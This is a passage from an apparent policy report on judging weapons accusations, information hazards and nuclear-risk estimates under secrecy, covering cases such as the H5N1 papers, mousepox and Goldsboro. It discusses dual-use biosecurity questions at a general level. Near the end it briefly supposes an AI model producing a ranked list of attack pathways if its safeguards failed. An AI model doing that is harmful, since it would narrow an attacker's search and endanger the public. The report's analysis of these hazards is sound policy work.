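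Outsiders had two ways to test the claim that Iraq had weapons factories on trucks, but neither settled it before the invasion. Iraq's weapons declaration of December 2002 listed no such factories, but a government hiding them would also have left them out. UN inspectors looked for them too. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, their chief, Hans Blix, reported that they had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and workshops but no evidence of banned activity. People who already believed the claim could still argue that the trucks were easy to move.

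In May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that two captured trailers were the mobile laboratories. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for filling weather balloons with hydrogen, as Iraqis had said. In 2005 a presidential commission found that virtually all of the intelligence on the alleged mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied. Settling the matter required an occupying army's access to the whole country, which an assessor can't count on.

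### The origins of SARS-CoV-2

All three of those disputes began with one government accusing another. In the dispute over the virus that causes COVID-19, an international group of scientists tried to determine openly where the virus came from. In 2021, WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), whose 27 members served as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. The group held 27 plenary and 25 working group sessions, and WHO published the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* on 27 June 2025.

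Only 23 of them signed it. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and so did Carlos Morel, who resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman signed but objected in a footnote to assessing a laboratory accident at all.

SAGO had no original raw data from any source. WHO asked China for:

- more than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from patients in the first weeks of the pandemic;
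- details of the animals on sale at markets in Wuhan, and of the farms that supplied them;
- staff health records, audits and other safety documents from laboratories in Wuhan, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

China had provided none of this information by the time of publication, according to WHO (2025). Representatives of the Institute gave verbal assurances that it had followed the correct procedures, and the WHO team that visited in 2021 did not inspect the Institute.

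WHO also asked other governments for the evidence behind their intelligence reports. The United States did not grant access, and Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. German newspapers had reported in March 2025 that the BND had privately put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 per cent, but outsiders received none of the evidence for that estimate. The BND's earlier handling of Curveball is a reason to want that evidence, though it does not show that the estimate was wrong.

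SAGO read the public versions of the intelligence reports and found no new scientific facts in them. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, told Health Policy Watch that the material tended to be "very speculative, based on political opinions and not backed up by science". That seems harsh on the American assessments at least, which openly described their uncertainty. In 2021 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence, and one agency leaned towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. By 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy both favoured a laboratory incident, but for different reasons. The agencies disagreed even though they had far more access to secret information than any outside panel would get.

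SAGO concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It couldn't say when or where. It found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had never received the information needed to assess one. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table".

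An animal origin looks best supported partly because scientists could study it, while the evidence that would test its main rival, a laboratory leak, was withheld. SAGO was careful to say "available" evidence, but newspaper readers may not notice the word. But other evidence also supports an animal origin. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan Seafood Market or lived near it, and the virus has relatives in wild bats. A withheld audit might still change how scientists interpret these facts.

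In a white paper in April 2025, China's government said that the work on origins inside China was finished, suggested that the virus had arrived on frozen goods from abroad, and proposed investigating laboratories in other countries. SAGO disagreed that the work was finished and said that no new evidence supported the frozen-goods theory. But it accepted that laboratories elsewhere that had worked on coronaviruses should also face scrutiny.

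China has withheld data that supports a natural origin, so its refusals are not necessarily a sign that there was an accident to hide. In January 2020 Chinese researchers took swabs at the market, but the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention did not release some of the genetic data until 2023. SAGO heard about the data only after foreign researchers had analysed it. They found DNA from animals that can catch the virus in the same stalls as swabs that tested positive for it. SAGO calls this the most compelling evidence so far of a possible spillover from animals. A government may also want to hide other embarrassing things, such as a trade in live wild animals.

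SAGO's first term ended in October 2025. In February 2026, 23 of the original members set out their views for a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, *COVID's origins* (2026). Its opening, reprinted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, repeats that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source and that certainty is impossible without more data. They said they were writing because politicization and speculation showed no sign of easing. Kamat (2026), in *Where did COVID-19 come from?*, a newspaper column about the comment, notes that China says it has already shared all relevant information. WHO has called for new members for a second term, who will start with much the same gaps in the data.

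### How much an accusation should count

The American government made its accusations about Sverdlovsk, Laos and Iraq with similar conviction, and each time said it couldn't show everything it knew. It was right about Sverdlovsk, wrong about Iraq, and probably wrong about at least the yellow spots in Laos. Denials were no more reliable. The Soviet Union denied both the anthrax release and the toxin attacks, and Iraq truthfully denied having the mobile factories. An outsider who always trusted Meselson, the most prominent independent sceptic, would have been wrong about Sverdlovsk for a decade.

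To judge how far to trust a government's public accusations, an outsider needs its record of false alarms, and most of that record is also secret. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 suspicious events involve a secret weapons programme, and that a government makes a public accusation in 16 of those 20 cases. If it also accuses wrongly in 4 of the other 80, then 16 of its 20 accusations are true and people should mostly believe it. If it accuses wrongly in 32 of the 80, only 16 of its 48 accusations are true, or one in three. The accusations would sound the same in both cases, so an outsider couldn't tell from them alone which error rate applied.

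A security clearance would help, since a reader of the Curveball file could have seen that Americans had hardly any access to him. But it wouldn't be enough, because Meselson saw the CIA's evidence on Sverdlovsk and still doubted the right answer. In both that case and the yellow spots case, other people could check the decisive evidence because it was physical and neither the accuser nor the accused controlled it. Such evidence doesn't always survive. Sellers or officials had probably removed many of the animals from the Wuhan market before researchers came to take samples, and if nobody tested those animals at the time, no government has results to release.

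## How a published risk pathway can help an attacker

A detailed account of a risk pathway that begins with a deliberate attack starts to resemble a plan. Even if every government declassified its files, a panel would still have to judge for itself how much each paragraph would help an attacker, and decide what to publish.

### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a bomb blueprint, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. A general idea can be hazardous because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, which American scientists had not known for certain when they started.

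An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially harmful possibility, even one already public. Most ways to do harm would fail or do little damage, so an attacker has to search for the few that would work. Anyone who narrows that search helps the attacker, even without adding new information. Authors easily overlook this hazard because their usual defence, that everything they wrote was already in the literature, doesn't address it.

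At least twice, people trying to prevent the use of biological weapons seem to have encouraged others to pursue them. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons, suggested to Japan that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed them and used them in China. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. In a 1999 memo that a journalist found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, wrote that it had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda's programme came to nothing, and two anecdotes don't show how often warnings backfire.

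Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A panel that published a chapter with an obvious gap would run the same risk.

### Ranking the worst pathways

A useful assessment ranks threats from most to least serious so that a minister can decide which to prepare for first on a limited budget. An attacker under the same constraint could use that ranking to choose a method of attack.

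Suppose there are 50 conceivable pathways, three of which would lead to catastrophe, and a group can try only one. If it chooses at random, it has a 6 per cent chance of picking one of the three. If it has a correct ranking, it will always pick one of them. Real attackers don't choose at random and probably already know that some pathways would fail, so a published ranking would help them less than this example suggests. It could still help them a lot, even if it contained no new data or ideas.

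Bostrom concludes that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. Careful review therefore makes a panel's ranking more hazardous, because it would give an attacker the same reason to trust the ranking that it gives a minister.

Governments already accept some attention hazards. They publish lists of the microbes and toxins that need special controls, because laboratories and exporters have to know what the rules cover. Those lists are fairly broad, with dozens of entries, most of which would not surprise anyone who had read about biological weapons. A ranking of specific pathways, with notes on where the defences fail, would narrow an attacker's search much further.

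How much a published pathway helps an attacker depends on its level of detail. People have discussed for decades whether engineered pandemics could be worse than natural ones, so a panel that says they could be gives little away. Naming the most promising change to a particular virus could tell an attacker what to try. Similarly, a saboteur learns little from the statement that a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but could learn a lot from a ranking of the false signals that a crew would find hardest to recognise as false.

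Bostrom admits that studying existential risk could do more harm than good. He says one likes to believe that it helps on balance, but he doesn't base this on a calculation.

### How dangerous is a particular finding?

Lewis and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat each decision as a choice between openness and secrecy. Most biological knowledge has some good and some bad uses, and either course can backfire. Their advice amounts to four questions about a finding:

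- How much does it add to what is already widely available?
- Is it the hardest missing piece?
- Who could use it?
- Would it help defenders more than attackers?

A weapon usually requires several pieces of knowledge, so how much a published pathway helps an attacker depends on which piece it supplies. Suppose a project has five steps, and a group has a 90 per cent chance of managing each of the first four but only a 5 per cent chance of managing the fifth. Its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. Publishing the solution to one of the easy steps leaves that chance below 4 per cent, while publishing the solution to the hard step raises it to about 66 per cent. An expert author may not notice which step is hard for everyone else.

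Whether a risk pathway is safe to publish also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, it is fairly safe to share an insight that is easy to discover, because they probably have it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may never discover even an easy insight on their own. A paragraph might therefore be safe to publish if a rival state were the only concern, but unsafe because amateurs could also use it.

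How much a published pathway helps an attacker also changes over time. In the online essay *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that when scientists published the smallpox genome, nobody could build a virus from its written sequence, so publication wasn't particularly dangerous. The technology for making DNA later became cheap. A panel's reports stay online for decades, so the panel would need to guess what readers will be able to do with them in 2045.

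When in doubt, Lewis and colleagues lean towards caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. Judge Warren reasoned the same way in the *Progressive* case, and their argument has the same weakness as his unless the benefits of publication are properly weighed.

### Mousepox, 2001

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had genetically modified the mousepox virus, and that the modified virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary kind. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than war did. The worry was that a similar change might let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

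The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Critics thought information about how to make smallpox worse could only be dangerous. Two other scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. If the result was predictable, specialists learned little from the paper, but it still drew everybody else's attention to the possibility.

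Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which prompted work on drugs. Although this benefit is real and the harm remains hypothetical, Lewis and colleagues think disclosure needed a stronger justification here than in most cases, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation and the result provided much of the knowledge needed to create it.

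### Bird flu, 2011–12

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Both teams worked with ferrets, whose flu resembles human flu in some respects. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. The American government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how the teams should communicate their results.

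The board's advice was not binding, and accounts of it differ. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing the papers. But according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board described its advice the same way in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The confusion is understandable, since the board's first recommendation, reprinted in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, was that neither paper should be published with complete data.

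In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Until then nobody had been sure that H5N1 could spread between mammals, and now countries could prepare for it, but the details might help someone build such a virus on purpose. The recommendation was unanimous, and the members called it unprecedented in the life sciences. In 2005 the same board had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication.

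Health officials in countries with infected birds would want the redacted details so that they could watch for similar changes in local viruses, and somebody would have to decide which officials and laboratories could have them. The journals *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider redaction only if there was a way to do this, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The American government was still looking for one the following March.

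In the meantime, leading flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days, and WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because public health agencies needed the information urgently and nobody could set up a system in time to share it with them. It preferred full publication after a delay, during which officials would review the safety of the research and explain it to the public.

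Paul Keim, the board's chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, did not support publishing in full, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota infectious disease centre that runs a news service. Keim said afterwards that he was disappointed, CIDRAP's *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* reports. Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals were among the meeting's 22 participants. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected that society should decide how much safety is enough, not experts "who have a horse in the race". He had a point, though the people with a stake in the papers were also among those who understood them best.

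The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the two papers. It had new data on the virus in nature and a classified briefing from security officials. One author had also explained that the modified virus was not lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific revisions.

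The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse soon, that the data might improve surveillance, and that withholding the data could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper provided information somebody could soon misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. Both papers came out in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

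That November the board suggested four signs that a bird flu study might need restricting: it creates a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or expertise. But it conceded that its assessments "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". Six of its 18 voting members had disagreed with the rest about Fouchier's paper, though all 18 had considered the same papers with the same tools. Outsiders cannot tell how much the classified briefing affected the vote. The dispute had also given the idea of a contagious H5N1 months of worldwide publicity, which redacting the data could not have prevented.

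### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

In 2013 American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They reported that the antitoxins for the seven known types, A to G, did not neutralise the new one, which became known as type H. They asked to publish without putting the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed.

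Although withholding the sequence looked like a responsible way to handle a data hazard, other laboratories needed it, along with the material, to develop an antitoxin and to check whether the claim was true. Some of them eventually received strains of the bacterium and found that the toxin resembled a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Their results appeared in print in 2016. Withholding the sequence probably helped an overstated threat survive in the scientific literature for more than two years. A panel writing in 2014 could have followed all its own rules, cited two peer-reviewed papers, and still wrongly reported that the toxin had no treatment.

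Keim, who had wanted to redact the bird flu papers, wrote a commentary on the reassessment. Lewis and colleagues quote him as saying that scientists have an ethical duty to let others counter a potential harm, as well as to reduce the dangers of their own work. Lewis and colleagues think this case favoured at least limited disclosure. The worst plausible outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since even state programmes had struggled to spread toxins widely.

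### The unilateralist's curse

The mousepox researchers chose to publish, unlike the toxin researchers, who withheld information. Often several groups hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this leads to too much disclosure even if every group is careful and wants what is best for the world.

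Suppose ten groups have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that a particular group stays silent is 0.95, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent. With 20 groups it would be 64 per cent, and with 50 it would be 92 per cent. For *N* groups that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The average opinion of the groups might be very sensible, but the most optimistic group decides what happens.

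The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Real groups read the same journals and may follow the same guidelines, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. The chance of publication would be only 5 per cent, the same as for a single group, if they always erred together, and 50 per cent if no two ever erred on the same finding. The 5 per cent figure for a single group is also made up. It would be much lower for an obviously catastrophic finding, and higher for one only slightly more harmful than useful, where a small misjudgement can reverse the answer.

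Groups could protect themselves by sharing what they know before anyone publishes. But they may not know who else has made the discovery, and sharing it may be exactly what worries them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. After the war began, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb.

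A group's silence makes a difference only if none of the other nine would publish. So even if it can't consult them, it should ask whether it would still think publication safe if it knew that all nine had judged it unsafe. This should usually make it more cautious, and more so as the number of groups grows.

The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done great good. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of an American missile attack was false. The post quotes Bostrom and colleagues’ concession that it is unclear whether universal conformity would have had a good effect on history overall. Fear of punishment and ridicule already holds most people back, so a general rule against acting alone could easily make things worse. This argument is persuasive about science and politics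 in general but less so about weapons, and the post itself accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe and useful sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 86 per cent. A panel that needs every government's consent could therefore lose many such sentences without preventing any of the hundreds of people who had read a draft from releasing a dangerous one.

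### Tacit knowledge

Some scholars of weapons programmes think worries about published risk pathways give too much weight to written information. They argue that attackers mostly lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and cannot get from a written account. For example, a baker who can feel when the dough is ready may be unable to explain it in a recipe.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article based partly on interviews with bomb designers, who stressed judgement and experience. They suggested that if designers stopped passing on their skills, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb. They also cited how long other countries took to build one. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb only in 1949, although the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Britain needed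 until 1952, although its scientists had worked on the American project. These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to move knowledge between people and sites, partly because secrecy kept scientists from talking to each other. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant, written instructions weren't enough, and specialists had to come and help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed.

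Crawford and colleagues cite the same book for a more worrying point. If a lack of precise details about how to do the work has held back weapons programmes, publishing those details could be especially dangerous. The disagreement is about how much of the missing know-how can be written down. Know-how that can't be written down protects everyone, but a good description of the rest might give an attacker the hardest missing piece.

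In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the US government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb from open literature. Three people took part in all. When they wanted to run a test, they described it and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

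That result counts against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge, since the physicists had no experienced designer to teach them. But they never had to obtain plutonium or build anything, and they were given the results of imaginary tests that a real team would have had to carry out. They could also check much of a bomb design by calculation. Biologists can't do this to the same extent, because living things often behave differently from one laboratory to the next. The experiment shows that trained people could design a bomb using a library instead of a mentor, but it provides little evidence about what an amateur could do in a laboratory.

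AI has reopened the question because someone whose experiment has failed can describe it to an AI model and ask what went wrong, which they can't do with a paper. This is part of the help an experienced colleague provides. The model still can't supply hands-on skill, and researchers have begun to run trials to measure how much it helps novices. Crawford and colleagues also argue that better laboratory automation makes information a more important bottleneck than applied skill.

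AI may also weaken obscurity as a low-effort form of protection. Lewis and colleagues suggest that scientists can sometimes rely on obscurity, for instance by writing in jargon or not spelling out how someone might misuse a result. They warn that this may not last as science becomes more accessible. A reader can ask an AI model to explain the jargon and connect papers that no human author has discussed together.

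The need for tacit knowledge offers the least protection against an attention hazard, because a government with skilled biologists may lack only a reason to choose one pathway over another. Japan seems to have been in that position before it read the Geneva Protocol. An AI model might produce a ranked list of pathways if its safeguards failed, but the reader would have trouble telling whether the list was right. An intergovernmental panel's list would be easier to trust because it would name the experts who had checked it.

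## What missing evidence does to a risk estimate

One way to estimate the risk of nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic is to combine three quantities: how often dangerous events occur, the chance that one escalates into a catastrophe, and how much harm the catastrophe would do.

expected deaths per year = dangerous events per year × chance that an event escalates × deaths if it does

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) breaks risk down in much the same way and adds that an estimate needs a time horizon. If each of the three quantities could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the risk estimate could be off by a factor of 27.

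Outsiders know some of the inputs, can work out others, and lack the rest:

| | Public | Outsiders can infer | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: events | Past crises, some old accidents and false alarms | Explosive tests, new missile bases | Most recent accidents and false alarms |
| Nuclear: escalation | Official doctrine, memoirs, old files | Roughly how long leaders would have to decide | Launch procedures, what rivals believed in a crisis |
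| Nuclear: consequences | Records of past explosions, climate and crop models | Warhead numbers and approximate power | Targets |
| Biological: events | Natural outbreaks, a few countries' accident reports | Some past weapons programmes | Most accidents, current weapons programmes |
| Biological: escalation | How known diseases spread | How fast a new disease is spreading | Attackers' skill and intentions |
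| Biological: consequences | Deaths in past epidemics | Deaths that governments failed to report | Weak points in national defences |

### Counting warheads from outside

Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, working outside government, used budget documents, testimony to Congress, treaty declarations and counts of missiles, submarines and bombers to estimate that the American stockpile held about 5,100 warheads. In May 2010 the government revealed that the number had been 5,113 the previous September, so their estimate was off by about a quarter of one per cent.

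The US stockpile was easy to estimate, though, because the government had already released its totals for the early Cold War and officials had said roughly how much they planned to cut. Estimates for China have varied much more. In 2011 a team at Georgetown University suggested, partly from evidence about tunnels, that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when the usual outside estimate was about 240. Most specialists rejected the higher number, but China has never published a total that would settle the matter. In 2021 researchers found more than 200 new Chinese missile silos in commercial satellite images but couldn't tell from the images how many would hold missiles.

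### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests and can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

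On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna then cited that reply in rejecting the charge (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

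Another American official gave more details on 17 February, including a time of 9:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who saw only the first might easily have thought that the CTBTO had cleared China.

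Independent checks have not settled the dispute:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the region. Its head of seismology told NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak, came from a single station, and could have been natural.
- Satellite images neither supported nor disproved the charge, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by a Washington think tank.
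- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's data for signals resembling those of earlier events. He found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on the day in question. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry.

An inspection of the site might have helped, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, and nine more countries, including China and the United States, must ratify it first. The Polish think tank PISM (2026) notes that the dispute gets harder to resolve as time passes. Both governments have a stake in the answer. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and China called the accusation a pretext for doing so.

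If the CTBTO's monitoring network detects nothing, how far an assessor should lower her suspicion of a nuclear test depends on the size of the alleged explosion. Suppose she starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that a country tested a bomb on a given day. If the network would detect 99 per cent of tests of the suspected size, her suspicion should fall to about 0.25 per cent. If it would detect only 10 per cent of them, her suspicion should fall only to about 18 per cent. The CTBTO publishes the network's detection limit, so she can tell roughly which case applies.

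Seismologists can also estimate how many small events they miss, because small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular ratio. Kitov plotted more than 5,000 events recorded around the Chinese test site since 2003 and found fewer below magnitude 4 than that ratio predicts, so the official list must omit many real ones. Nobody knows of a similar ratio for nuclear near misses.

### Goldsboro and Able Archer

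On 24 January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without exploding. The physicist Ralph Lapp wrote the next year that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed, while officials maintained that the public had not been in danger. In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser published a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at a government weapons laboratory. Jones disputed some of Lapp's details but agreed that the accident had been extremely serious, and he believed that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

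An assessor writing in 2012 would have had to choose between a physicist's claim and an official denial. The memo made the claim far more credible, but it doesn't provide a probability. To estimate one, an assessor would need to know how often that kind of switch failed in a crash and how likely the American government was to mistake an accidental explosion for a Soviet attack.

Historians have changed their minds more than once about Able Archer, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces took unusual precautions during the exercise. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not genuinely feared an attack. But a presidential advisory board that reviewed the evidence in 1990 thought the United States might unknowingly have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The government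 kept the board's report secret until 2015. The historian Simon Miles has since used Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Soviet leaders were never close to war over the exercise.

Declassification made Goldsboro look more dangerous, but it has left historians disagreeing about Able Archer. The danger there depended mostly on what a few Soviet leaders believed, and American files can't fully establish that.

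Nobody knows how many other incidents there were. The Pentagon's official list has 32 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980, but a document obtained by Schlosser recorded at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of the 700 were probably far less serious than the 32, so the two counts do not show that the government hid 95 per cent of its near misses. A 1980 Senate report gave a rare official count of false alarms, finding that American warning systems had produced 147 in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack. No comparable Soviet count is public.

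### Twelve incidents, or sixty?

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London think tank Chatham House, lists 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons came close to being used. For an illustration with round numbers, suppose the public record contains 12 near misses in 75 years and each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The yearly risk is then

12 × 0.01 ÷ 75 = 0.0016

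or 0.16 per cent. The risk over 50 years is 1 − 0.9984^50, or about 8 per cent.

If the 12 known incidents are half of the total, the 50-year risk rises to 15 per cent. If they are a fifth, it rises to 33 per cent. In the second case, the assessor's estimate is about a quarter of what it should be, even though she has made no mistake about the incidents she knows of.

Secret files might also lower the risk estimate, because governments hide their safeguards as well as their failures. Suppose the files showed that every incident had to get past one more independent check that would stop nine out of ten. Each incident's chance of escalating would drop to 0.1 per cent, and even 60 incidents would then imply a lower risk than the original 12 did. The hidden incidents might also be milder than the known ones, since the worst incidents are harder to keep secret.

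| Incidents in 75 years | Chance that each escalates | Risk per year | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, all public | 1% | 0.16% | 8% |
| 24, half public | 1% | 0.32% | 15% |
| 60, a fifth public | 1% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 60, a fifth public | 1% for the known 12, 0.1% for the others | 0.22% | 11% |
| 60, a fifth public | 0.1% | 0.08% | 4% |

Hidden incidents may also raise the risk less than the third row suggests because none of the incidents led to nuclear war, and 60 incidents without war are better evidence of effective safeguards than 12. An assessor who knew nothing else could use Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* harmless incidents, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next one will escalate, which is one in 14 after 12 incidents and one in 62 after 60. Multiplying by the frequency of incidents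 gives a risk of 1.1 per cent a year with 12 incidents and 1.3 per cent with 60, so including the hidden incidents barely changes the estimate.

Those yearly figures are probably too high, because the rule starts by treating a 90 per cent chance of escalation as no less plausible than a 1 per cent chance. But comparing them is still useful, because it shows that hidden incidents raise the estimate a lot only if the assessor has a separate reason to believe the 1 per cent figure, such as an engineer's study of what nearly failed. If her only evidence is that the world has survived so far, each hidden incident she finds is also another that the world survived, which lowers her estimate of the chance that any one incident will escalate.

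Assessors can try to estimate the number of hidden incidents by comparing two incomplete lists, as ecologists do when they count fish. Suppose historians found eight incidents in government files and eight in memoirs, with four in both, making 12 in all. The files contain half of the incidents in the memoirs, so perhaps they contain half of all incidents. The total would then be 16, with four still unknown. The method works only if appearing in one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of appearing in the other. For near misses, the two are probably linked, because officers write about what the government has already released and the best-kept secrets appear in neither list. The true number is therefore likely to be higher than the estimate.

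Laboratory accidents raise similar problems. The American programme that regulates work with the most dangerous microbes and toxins publishes a yearly count of reported releases. There are typically around 200, and very few make anyone ill. Most countries publish nothing like it. An assessor who estimates a worldwide total from the American figure has to assume that laboratories elsewhere are about as careful.

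### Estimating the chance of escalation

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, made a rough estimate of the risk that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. He then assumed a 10 to 50 per cent chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. This gave a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and all of that difference comes from the two escalation steps, which he could estimate only by judgement.

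Hellman wanted scientific bodies to assess nuclear risk properly. A member of the National Academies committee that reviewed nuclear risk methods wrote, in a book from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that Hellman's proposal led Congress to order the review.

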